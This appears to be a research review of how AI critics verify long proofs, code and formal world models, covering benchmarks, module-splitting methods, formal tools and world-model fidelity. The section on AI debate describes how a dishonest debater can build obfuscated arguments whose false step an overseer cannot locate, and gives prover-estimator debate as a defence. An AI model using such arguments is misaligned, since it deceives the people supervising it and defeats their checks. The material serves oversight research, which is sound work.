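The scoring differs too. A critic of an arXiv paper can sometimes name the right lemma by luck. For example, a critic that names 6 of a paper's 20 numbered results at random has a 30% chance of including the one with the known error. First Proof critics must also explain the error, so they can't succeed by luck in this way. The models may also have seen corrected versions of the arXiv papers during training, since those versions were public.

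Recall also has no obvious relationship with length. Full research papers are probably longer than First Proof answers, which each address a single question, yet recall was slightly lower on the First Proof answers. A fairer test would compare short and long papers within the arXiv dataset, although the longer papers might also contain harder arguments.

### Long proofs in simple notation

ProofGrid provides the best evidence that a critic can check longer proofs without becoming much less accurate. In its set of 300 short proofs, 90% had fewer than 50 lines. The ten best models were only slightly less accurate on the longer ones, and the very best stayed above 80% at every length shown. A few of the other 14 models declined more steeply, but the overall effect was modest for them too.

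Arkoudas and Batzoglou then tested models on 300 longer proofs. Automated theorem provers had produced the proofs, so all were correct until the researchers introduced an error into 53 of them, for example by reversing the conclusion of a step. They also added irrelevant premises to some steps as distractions. A critic had to find the first bad step and, if its conclusion did not follow, give a case in which the premises were true and the conclusion false. About 95% of the proofs had at most 150 steps, and even the longest, with a few hundred, was under 10,000 tokens. Length again made little difference, especially for the strongest models.

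These proofs are *flat*, which means that each step follows directly from earlier lines and none depends on a temporary assumption. Each step also lists the lines it uses, as in this example:

```
1. A or B           given
2. If A, then C     given
3. If B, then C     given
4. C                from 1, 2 and 3
```

A critic can check line 4 by reading four lines, whether the proof has 4 lines or 400. A longer proof has more steps to check, but the span of each flaw stays small, and the search stays easy because the critic is told where to look. A 50-page paper is a different task because it omits routine steps, relies on definitions from other papers and may not identify which earlier result a step uses.

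### Nested assumptions

Flat proofs also leave out a common way of reasoning, in which someone assumes a statement temporarily, sees what follows from it, and then drops the assumption. Suppose we know that C is true whenever A and B are both true:

```
1. Assume A
2.     Assume B
3.         C             from A and B
4.     If B, then C      from 2 and 3
5.     C                 from 3
```

Line 5 is wrong, even though it repeats line 3 exactly. Line 3 established C only under the assumption B, which ended before line 4. A critic has to remember which assumptions are still in force, and this gets harder when six are nested.

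Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested four leading models on 50 proofs that were both longer and more deeply nested. The proofs ranged from 720 to 987 lines, with an average of 216 sub-arguments that each began with an assumption. The typical sub-argument was about five levels deep. Only nine of the proofs contained an error, and each of those had just one. A critic that accepted every proof without reading it would have been right 82% of the time, but all four models did worse:

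| Model | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and first error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 44% |

Most of the mistakes must have been false alarms. GPT-5.4 was wrong about roughly 26 proofs, and it could have accepted at most 9 flawed ones, so it failed to accept at least 17 correct ones. A very low false-alarm rate per line could produce this result. If every proof had 839 lines, the average here, a critic that wrongly objected to one line in every 1,200 would reject about half of the correct proofs.

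The test cannot show whether length or nesting caused the decline, because both increased at once. Checking flat proofs of 800 lines and deeply nested proofs of 50 lines would help separate their effects. The researchers also conclude that the models' main difficulty was deciding whether a proof was correct, since having to locate the error lowered their scores by only two to four points. But only nine proofs had an error to locate, so the scores could not have fallen much further.

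Models that are better at writing proofs are not necessarily better at checking them. GPT-5.4 outperformed GPT-5.2 on ProofGrid's tasks of completing partial proofs, but scored 20 points lower on the full version of this checking task. With 50 proofs, a gap of that size is only slightly larger than chance might produce. Barkallah and colleagues also cite Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

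Inconsistency may be part of the problem. In the short proofs, GPT-5 objected three times to a step that skipped a required operation, but accepted a step with the same fault in another proof. Models also made elementary errors in proofs they wrote themselves. GPT-5.2, for instance, inferred P from "P or Q". Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each such proof by nine leading models and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. The models correctly said no every time and gave suitable counterexamples, so they were not simply rejecting everything. They could evidently recognise these errors but failed to do so while writing a longer argument. Models may also miss such errors when reviewing a longer argument, though this experiment did not test that.

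### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The number of proofs to check became a problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, selected from the model's attempts at about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A mathematician who read one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to read them all.

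OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

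The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this figure is a poor guide to how many contain errors, because nobody has independently checked most of the manuscripts. OpenAI had supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about those without a Lean version, Infobae reports. Even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians have to judge its assumptions and significance.

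Some of the manuscripts are hard even for specialists to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The quoted verdict identifies no faulty step, so a reader cannot tell whether it was based on an error in the proof or only on how surprising the claim was.

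The manuscripts could eventually provide a better test of critics. Researchers could score critics' reports on the 6 October versions against later corrections, as *PROBE* did with bug fixes. The manuscripts cover many lengths and subjects, so the test could compare long and short proofs within the same field, which none of the three Stanford comparisons does.

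## How much accuracy does splitting the artifact recover, and which flaws does it miss?

Splitting an artifact into parts and checking each in its own model call usually helps, but the gains on proofs have been modest. In the most demanding test, on AI answers to research questions, splitting raised recall from 54% to 66%. *PROBE*'s agents gained roughly tenfold from auditing repositories in many separate sessions, though part of the gain came from extra effort. Splitting works best when each part states its assumptions. It can miss a contradiction between assumptions if no single call compares them, and it may not help when people know a long argument is wrong but can't find the error.

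### Turning a proof into modules

The 54% and 66% come from Barkallah and colleagues, who call their method Pseudo-Formalization with Block Verification. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are easy to check partly because every lemma states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. The method gives ordinary mathematical prose a similar structure.

First, a language model rewrites the proof as a set of *modules*. Each module has premises, a conclusion and a proof, all in ordinary language, and lists the other conclusions it uses. Modules can't depend on each other circularly, but they can be nested, so that a lemma inherits definitions from the proposition it helps to prove. The model is instructed not to repair or strengthen the argument, because fixing a mistake would hide it from the critic. Another model call compares each module with the original and sends back any that changes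 the meaning.

Next, the critic checks each module in a separate call. It is given the module, the premises the module inherits, and the premises and conclusions of the results the module uses, but not their proofs. The critic assumes those results are true and decides whether the module's proof establishes its conclusion. It also checks that the module has met the premises of each result before using it. If every module really is correct and the rewriting was faithful, the theorem is correct.

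Finally, a model called the calibrator combines the reports. It drops trivial complaints and objections that apply only to the rewritten version and matches the rest to places in the original proof. The researchers can repeat the procedure and pool the reports, as they did with the whole-proof critic.

The olympiad solution about the set *S* shows how this can expose a cross-component flaw. In outline, the relevant modules were:

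```
Earlier result
  Conclusion:  S never contains both d and -d

Lemma 5.1
  Uses:        the earlier result
  Proof:       treats all nonzero numbers in S as having the same sign
```

In the original solution, a reader had to remember exactly what the earlier passage had proved. In the call that checked Lemma 5.1, the critic was given that conclusion and could see that it was too weak. The flaw still spans two components, but the critic no longer had to search for the second.

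### What the context theorem guarantees

Barkallah and colleagues prove that the amount of text in each call need not grow with the length of the proof. The theorem has two conditions. The modules must be short and use few others, and the nesting must be shallow. If no module's text exceeds length *L* and the nesting is at most *D* levels deep, each call needs a context of at most a constant times

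*L*(*L* + *D* + 1).

The number of modules, *n*, does not appear in this bound. Suppose every module has at most 300 words, uses at most five others and sits inside at most three. Each call then includes at most nine pieces of text, or 2,700 words in total. Adding modules to the proof increases the number of calls but does not raise this limit.

The theorem shows that a model of fixed size can carry out a given checking procedure in short calls, but it does not limit the error rate or show that the procedure gives the right answers. A critic that misses 30% of the flawed modules it reads will still miss 30% of them however short its calls are, and its false alarms will still add up as the number of modules grows. The researchers expect shorter calls to be more accurate because models often do worse on longer inputs, but that claim needs its own evidence.

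The theorem also assumes that the proof is well organised. A translator could put an entire difficult argument into one module, and the result would be no easier to check. On the competition proofs, the average length of a module check did not grow with the length of the proof. But those proofs average only about nine steps, and the researchers capped the nesting at three levels, so this does not show that a model could divide a 50-page paper equally well.

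### How much the method gained

On the First Proof answers, the method had higher recall than the whole-proof critic and similar precision (77% against 76% in a single run). The gain in recall amounts to about three errors, which could be chance. Additional runs raised the method's recall to 71% but barely raised the whole-proof critic's, so giving that critic more attempts would not have matched the method's recall.

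After eight runs on the competition proofs, the method had about the same recall as the whole-proof critic but wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On the research papers, it found more of the known errors, though it still missed roughly 40% of them, and it made fewer reports that matched no known error. The advantage also held for smaller and larger versions of GPT-5.4 on 35 of these papers.

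The researchers tested the method with parts removed. A single call that read the rewritten proof, with no separate module checks, still did better than a call that read the original, so stating the premises and conclusions helped even without splitting. Splitting without rewriting did much worse. When the model saw the whole solution but judged one original step at a time, it needed about 56 calls per proof to match the ordinary critic's recall from one call. It did worse still when each call saw only the problem and a single step.

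Removing the faithfulness check lowered accuracy slightly and cut the cost by about a quarter. Removing the calibrator's judgement had the largest effect, and the full method then did worse than the ordinary whole-proof critic. This may be partly because the benchmark also counts as errors any steps that rely on an earlier mistake. A module check does not flag these steps because it assumes that earlier results are right, but the calibrator can trace how a mistake affects later steps. The calibrator can also regrade the original steps and add errors that the module checks missed, so the full method does not depend on separate checks alone.

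### Spelling out every step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) made a critic justify each step instead of just looking for mistakes. The critic rewrites the step in more detail and lists the facts it takes from the proof, the outside theorems it uses and the routine rules that connect them. It must prove each outside theorem or cite a precise source, and show that the theorem applies. Steps that the critic can neither justify nor refute stay open, and if it stops making progress, it rejects the proof.

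Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written answers to First Proof questions, 10 flawed and 11 valid. It rejected all 10 flawed proofs and located an error in each, but it also rejected 3 valid ones. A simpler critic that read each proof sentence by sentence, without the detailed bookkeeping, caught 9 flawed proofs and accepted 9 valid ones, so both critics judged 18 of the 21 correctly.

The three false rejections involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof relied on a group being linear, which researchers in that field take for granted but the general definition does not require, and the critic did not add the assumption. Another divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which experts assume are positive but the stated conditions allowed to be zero. A strict critic can't easily distinguish an unstated convention from a missing assumption.

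Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. He suspects the model had seen First Proof material in training. The strict critic could also search the web, and Sun discarded and repeated any run whose logs showed exposure to that material.

### Rejecting a proof after any objection

Another approach is to check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with majority voting, which barely improved results. Voting misses an error that only a minority of runs find. If a critic finds a certain error in 30% of its runs, and the runs are independent, at least one of five runs will find it 83% of the time, but a majority will find it only 16% of the time.

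False alarms accumulate in the same way, although both effects are probably smaller in practice because repeated runs tend to agree.

Huang and colleagues tested three ways to check a proof. The simplest checks the whole proof repeatedly. Another divides the proof into short passages and has the critic focus on each in turn. The third, *progressive* version checks the whole proof, then halves, then quarters, stopping as soon as it finds an error, so three rounds take at most seven checks. This version was the most accurate for the computation it used, because it skips detailed checks on proofs with obvious mistakes.

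On 1,000 olympiad solutions, the progressive version raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5 mini (August 2025) rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct solutions that the model accepted from 92% to 85%. Some of those extra rejections may have been right. The researchers examined 20 solutions labelled correct that the full GPT-5 model had rejected, and judged that 9 contained a critical error, 9 a minor one and 2 no real error. But 18 of 20 such rejections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B (April 2025) were baseless, so rejecting a proof after one objection makes sense only if the critic rarely raises baseless ones.

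### Formal evidence for single steps

A program can also check some steps mechanically. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a proof into small inferences, about 16 on average, and selects around five suspicious ones. A model translates each of these into Lean and then tries to prove or refute it. If it can do neither within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive and does not count against the proof.

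In one solution, the equations 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14 supposedly gave *a* = 4/3. Lean verified that this was impossible. Wang and colleagues give the correct value as 4/5, but that is also wrong. Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* is 8/5. Their mistake doesn't affect the Lean proof, which shows only that *a* is not 4/3.

The Lean statement must also mean the same as the original step. If the translation drops a condition or weakens the claim, Lean may prove something true but irrelevant. FaithSieve therefore has a model compare the two and discard bad translations. Experts reviewed 135 translations and found 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the model had accepted. The filter still helped, since first-error accuracy fell from 81% to 71% when the researchers loosened it.

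With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve correctly judged 81% of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72% for a single reading. A correct judgment meant accepting a sound proof or identifying the first wrong step of a flawed one. On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve raised the share from 75% to 84.5%. These gains came from fewer false alarms and better identification of the first error. Both methods missed eight flawed olympiad proofs, and FaithSieve missed six flawed university-level proofs, compared with four for the single reading.

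The step-by-step methods therefore improved different parts of the task:

| Method and test | Flawed proofs rejected, one whole reading | Flawed proofs rejected, with method | Correct proofs accepted, one whole reading | Correct proofs accepted, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict step-level, 21 proofs | 80% | 100% | 67% | 73% |
| Progressive pessimistic, 1,000 proofs | 66% | 82% | 92% | 85% |
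| FaithSieve, 350 olympiad proofs | 96% | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| FaithSieve, 200 university proofs | 94% | 91% | 83% | 93% |

The rows use different models and proofs, so they do not show which method is best. The strict test also credited the critic for rejecting a flawed proof only if it located an error.

In a sample of 50 problems with GPT-5.4, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per proof, 137 times as many as a single reading. To test whether the extra computation explained the gains, Wang and colleagues used a similar amount to have a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each of 200 other solutions 241 times. Taking the most common answer gave 51% accuracy, compared with 61% for FaithSieve. The gains also depended on checking small units. When the researchers applied the checks to the original, coarser steps of the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 61%, below that of a single reading.

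### Modules that cannot both work

A critic can check every module correctly and still miss a flaw in how they fit together. Consider the design of a wireless sensor with a 2,400 milliamp-hour battery and a radio that draws 10 milliamps:

```
Command module
  Assumes:     the radio is always on
  Guarantees:  the sensor answers every command within one second

Battery module
  Assumes:     the radio is on at most 2.5% of the time
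  Guarantees:  the battery lasts at least a year
```

The command module is correct if the sensor answers within a second of hearing a command. The battery module is also correct, because with the radio on 2.5% of the time, the average current is 0.25 milliamps and the battery lasts 2,400/0.25 = 9,600 hours, or 400 days. With the radio always on, it would last ten days. The sensor can therefore answer every command within a second or run for a year, but not both.

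Neither module check would reveal that the two assumptions conflict, because nothing in either call prompts the critic to compare them. A final module could combine the results into a valid theorem that if both assumptions hold, the sensor is fast and lasts a year. The theorem is true only because the assumptions never hold together, so it doesn't apply to any sensor that someone could build. A critic that checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises may accept the theorem, so it also has to check whether the premises can all be true.

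A model would probably notice the contradiction if both assumptions appeared in one short call. It would be harder to find among 300 modules with five assumptions each, because they contain more than a million pairs of assumptions. Even checking every pair might miss some contradictions. For example, any two of the assumptions *x* < *y*, *y* < *z* and *z* < *x* can be true together, but all three cannot.

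### Assume-guarantee reasoning

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a formal way to catch such conflicts, first developed for programs that run at the same time. Each component has an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its own behaviour. A checker first shows that each component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. It then shows that every assumption follows from other components' guarantees or from known facts about the environment. Finally, it shows that the guarantees together imply what the whole system is supposed to do.

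Suppose the component that controls the sensor's radio guarantees that the radio is on for 90 seconds in every hour. That is 2.5% of the time, so the battery module's assumption holds, but the command module's does not. No other schedule would satisfy both. The contradiction now appears as a failed check between two stated claims, and a critic can find it without reading how any module works.

The order of the argument also matters. Suppose two programs each send a file only after receiving the other's. Each will send its file if the other does, but both will wait forever. A safe basic rule is to order the components so that each assumption relies only on guarantees already established. More elaborate rules allow some circular dependence but need extra conditions to exclude cases like this one.

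Splitting the artifact requires a complete interface for every component. If cold weather shortens the battery's life and the battery module's interface omits temperature, no check will cover whether the sensor will be used outdoors. In the earlier note-deletion program, a critic could easily find the missing ownership check if the interface of `archive.remove` required one. Without that requirement, each function would pass when checked separately. Writing a complete interface means finding everything the component relies on, including what its designers never thought to mention. Sun's three false rejections show that this is hard even in mathematics, where authors try to state their assumptions.

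Complete interfaces can also be long. The context theorem applies only if modules are short and each uses few others. If a module depends on hundreds of conditions elsewhere, a critic must either read a long interface and lose much of the benefit of splitting, or leave some conditions out.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Even complete interfaces do not help if a critic can't tell which module is wrong. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. They were studying *AI debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers. In the recursive form, one breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other challenges one of them, and they repeat this until they reach a claim a person can judge.

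*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One system writes a large code change, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to a single library call, then to which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

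This works only if the critic can find the weak point. Suppose that someone multiplies two large primes to get a 617-digit number and keeps the primes secret. A quick mathematical test can show that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal either factor. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, in two parts:

1. It has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor from *X* up to its square root.

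One of these claims must be false, because the smaller of the two primes lies in one of the ranges. But the honest debater can't say which without knowing more about the factor, and no known practical method can find factors of such numbers. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges. After 20 rounds, only one of the 1,048,576 claims is false, so an opponent who picks at random will almost certainly pick a true one.

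The flaw here is local because a critic can understand the faulty claim without reading the rest of the argument, but the critic still can't work out whether the claim is false. Splitting the argument gives the critic less to read at a time but doesn't make that claim easier to check. The honest debater can reply that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long correct argument. Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct misleading arguments of this kind in debates about physics problems, so the difficulty is not limited to factoring.

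Writing out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Debate therefore breaks arguments down and explores only part of them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's task. A *prover* still divides its claim into smaller claims, but its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, so the estimator wins.

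In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the first two claims a probability of 50%. The prover needs both to be true, but it doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that one of the probabilities is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator, using about as much computation as a dishonest prover, can beat it on average without having to identify the false claim.

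An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A program with many overlapping tests may meet this condition, because doubt about any single test leaves the overall case strong. A long proof may fail to meet it if every step is essential. If an estimator gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 99.5%, the chance that all of them are true is below 1%. Even if the prover can show that any one step is certain, doing so corrects the estimate for that step by only half a percentage point.

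The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This protects against false conclusions but could exclude many ordinary proofs unless the prover finds a more robust way to present them. The guarantees also hold only if people judge the smallest questions correctly and training leads both systems to play close to their best strategies.

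The protocol's main theorem was wrong in an early version of the paper because the definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the others, instead of the probability of each claim on its own. Three co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

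## What makes a formal world model easier or harder to check than code or a proof?

A program can check much of a formal world model's internal logic, but not whether the model leaves out something important about the world. A critic of a proof has most of what it needs in the text, and a critic of code can run the program and see what happens. A world model can run without errors and still describe the wrong situation, and a critic may need evidence from outside the model to find the mistake.

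### States, actions and transitions

To describe how an AI's actions affect the world, a formal world model usually lists the *states* the environment can be in, the *actions* available, and the *transitions* between states. For each state *s* and action *a*, the transitions give the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s*′. Here is a small model of a river with a floodgate:

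```
State:     river level, from 0 to 3 metres (3 is a flood)
Actions:   open the gate, or shut it
Transitions, each day:
  open     90%   level falls by 1, but not below 0
           10%   heavy rain: level stays the same
  shut     90%   level stays the same
           10%   heavy rain: level rises by 1, but not above 3
```

In this model, *P*(2 | 1, shut) is 10%. Suppose an AI opens the gate whenever the level reaches 2 metres and otherwise keeps it shut. If the river starts below 2 metres, it can rise to 2, but the open gate then stops it from rising further. A verifier can therefore prove that this policy never causes a flood in the model.

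When an uncertainty can't be given a reliable probability, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should give a set of possibilities and the verifier should show that the AI is safe under every one. They recommend this for human behaviour, which may be too complex to model both accurately and understandably.

Suppose the operator of an upstream reservoir can release enough water to raise the river by 2 metres in a day. If the model allows a release on any day, the verifier will reject the policy and give a counterexample in which the operator releases water when the level is 1 metre and the gate is shut. But it will also reject every other policy, because releases on three days in a row would cause a flood even with the gate open throughout. The modeller would have to assume some limit on releases, and a critic would then have to judge whether that limit is realistic.

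### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot inspect. |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models. People test whether it gives enough weight to specific models made by humans, such as those in the scientific literature. |
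| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, possibly generated with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The safety specification must hold in every possible world. |

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model that a language model writes as a program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. AI critics could help with the audit, but level 3 as defined still requires human experts to audit the whole model.

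Level 4 would rely less on expert judgement, but even a perfect model of physics would leave some questions open. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

Some critics of the approach argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a reviewer, who can question the 10% chance of heavy rain because it appears in the model. But a modeller who forgets the upstream reservoir has also assumed, without writing it down, that nobody will release water from it.

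### What ARIA plans and what exists

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to make formal models and proofs practical at a much larger scale. Its director, Ammann, sets out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2 of the programme's thesis (May 2026). In the first version, from early 2024, the aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and is focusing on tools that would make society more resilient. It also moved £18 million from training AI models to developing these tools, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected.

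Under the new plan, people and AI systems would write world models and specifications together, moving back and forth between informal and formal descriptions. Many AI agents would then produce programs and proofs, which a small, trusted program would check. People would mainly audit the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker takes these as given. ARIA wants tools that help by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, which AI critics could do. Another proposed tool would compare the model with observations while a system is running and report any that do not fit.

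Ammann describes most of this as a goal. The programme aims to develop a common language for models that mix software, physical processes and chance, and a database that accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some to allocate for applications, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

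The thesis also cites earlier successes, but these are in verified software. In DARPA's HACMS programme, formally verified components, such as the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can make software more secure, but not much evidence about whether people can review a model of an epidemic or an electricity grid, both of which ARIA lists as possible applications. For scientific models, Ammann suggests that the target may have to shift from correctness to consistency. That would be more achievable, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

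### What a program can check

A world model has *mechanical validity* if it runs and is internally well formed, which a program can check. In the floodgate model, a program can confirm that the probabilities for each action add up to 100%, that both actions have a defined result at every level, and that no transition leads to a level of 4 metres. If the modelling language also tracks units, it can reject a calculation that adds feet to metres. This kind of check could have caught the unit mismatch that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, if both programs had declared their units.

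Formal models can also make dependencies explicit. If every submodel lists the variables it reads, a critic that flags a rainfall figure as doubtful can find everything that relies on it without searching the text. In ordinary code and research proofs, readers often have to find these dependencies themselves.

The most powerful of these checks is counterexample search. A reviewer states a property that should always hold, and a program called a *solver* looks for a case in which it fails. *Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) used this method on a specification from the processor designer Arm. The specification covers a family of small processors and has the same form as a world model. One part defines the processor's state after it is switched on, and another defines how the state changes at each step.

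Reid explains in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* that the specification was 15,000 lines long and that Arm had already tested it thoroughly. But a test shows what happens in one case, and many important requirements are about what must never happen. Reid therefore wrote 38 *invariants*, which are statements that should always be true, and 23 other properties. He took some from the English text of Arm's manual and others from conversations with the processor's designers.

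To prove an invariant, the solver has to establish two things:

1. The invariant is true when the processor starts.
2. If all the invariants are true before a step, this one is still true afterward.

Together these cover every run of the processor, however long, although the solver checks only a single step. The same argument proves that the floodgate policy is safe, because the level starts below 3 metres and no step under that policy can raise it from below 3 to 3.

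Reid found 12 bugs in the formal specification, and Arm fixed them all. At least one was a cross-component flaw. Some variables were true when something was secure and others were true when it was not, and one part of the specification passed a variable of one kind to a function that expected the other. The most serious bug made the processor treat some memory accesses as secure in a version that was supposed to have no secure mode. Arm had tested that version much less than the one with security features. Many of the other bugs appeared only in rare combinations of events, such as an error while the processor is responding to another error. The solver could search these combinations, which the designers had trouble thinking of in full.

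The method needed a lot of human work, and its results were incomplete. Many early counterexamples started from states that a real processor could never reach, so Reid had to write and prove more invariants to exclude them. The solver ran out of time on two invariants for the simpler version of the processor and five for the other. The remaining proofs assume that all the invariants hold, so they were not yet conclusive, though they were still useful for finding bugs.

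A counterexample also shows only that two descriptions disagree, not which one is wrong. Reid found nine problems in the English manual, including a statement that was true of an earlier processor but that nobody had updated. Many other statements in the manual repeated the formal specification so closely that both could contain the same mistake, which is why he preferred broader properties. AI reviewers face a similar risk if the same AI model writes both the world model and the properties used to check it. Using a second AI model may not remove the risk, since the agents in *PROBE* tended to miss the same bugs.

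### Errors that no line contains

*Fidelity* means that a model represents the situation it is meant to represent. Suppose the floodgate model omits the reservoir upstream. Its probabilities still sum to one, its simulations look reasonable, and the proof of safety is valid. No line is false, so a critic can't quote one as the error. Span is undefined for such a flaw, because reading every component of the model together would not reveal it. A critic would have to know about the reservoir or think to ask what else can raise the river.

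Programs and proofs can have omissions too, such as the missing ownership check in the note-deletion program. But users eventually notice many of a program's failures, and developers use their reports to fix the program and write tests. No comparable test suite exists for checking a world model against reality. River records allow tests against past events, but they may contain few severe floods and none managed by an AI, and nobody can cause a flood to test the model.

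A wrong assumption can also spread through shared variables. Suppose a town has a floodgate, a pump and a river wall, and each has a 1% chance of being too weak for the next big storm. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a million. But if engineers designed all three from the same rainfall figure, and the 1% is the chance that this figure is too low, the probability that all three fail together is one in a hundred. A critic that reviews each submodel separately may approve all three, because each uses the shared figure correctly. But someone who notices the error has to correct it only once.

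### Wrong assumptions in verified software

Errors of this kind have occurred in software with formal proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each had a computer-checked proof. The proofs relied on assumptions about how networks, disks and operating systems behave, which amount to a small world model. Unverified code connected the verified program to these outside services and was supposed to make the assumptions true.

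The researchers found 16 bugs: 11 in or around the connecting layer, two in specifications and three in the verification tools. For example, one server was written as if a single read from the network would return a client's entire request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Another system relied on the network not to lose or repeat messages, but sent them by a method that can do both. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

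Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the *protocols*, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for such bugs. Reports from four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems were larger and had many more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the proofs probably prevented errors in the part they covered.

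To find the wrong assumptions, the researchers read the code and documentation, checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others, and ran the software in bad conditions. One of their tools repeated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail. The tests they assembled could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This approach works for a network because engineers can deliberately cause faults in it, which would be much harder to do with a river or an economy.

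One of the specification bugs was an omission. A system called IronFleet carried out each request only once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew of the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the intended guarantee differently. People can disagree about what a specification is supposed to say, which is another difficulty for critics.

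Fonseca and colleagues use the term *negative testing* for deliberately breaking something and checking whether the verifier rejects it. A reviewer could test a world model similarly by submitting a plan that experts know to be dangerous. If the verifier proves the plan safe, the model or the specification is missing something. This could expose an omission without anyone having to guess where it is, but only if the experts already know of a plan whose danger depends on what was left out.

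Verification tools can also fail. IronFleet's build tool could report that a program had passed when the theorem prover had crashed, even if the program asserted something false. A mechanical check of a world model is therefore only as reliable as the software that performs it.

These bugs occurred in connecting layers, specifications and auxiliary tools that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so a critic would have known where to concentrate. In a world model, by contrast, nearly every line is an assumption about something outside the software.

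### World models written by AI

AI systems can already write small world models that run, but it is less clear whether the models represent the right situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on turning written descriptions into *partially observable stochastic games*. Like the floodgate model, these games have states, actions and transitions, but they can include several players, each of whom may see only part of what is happening.

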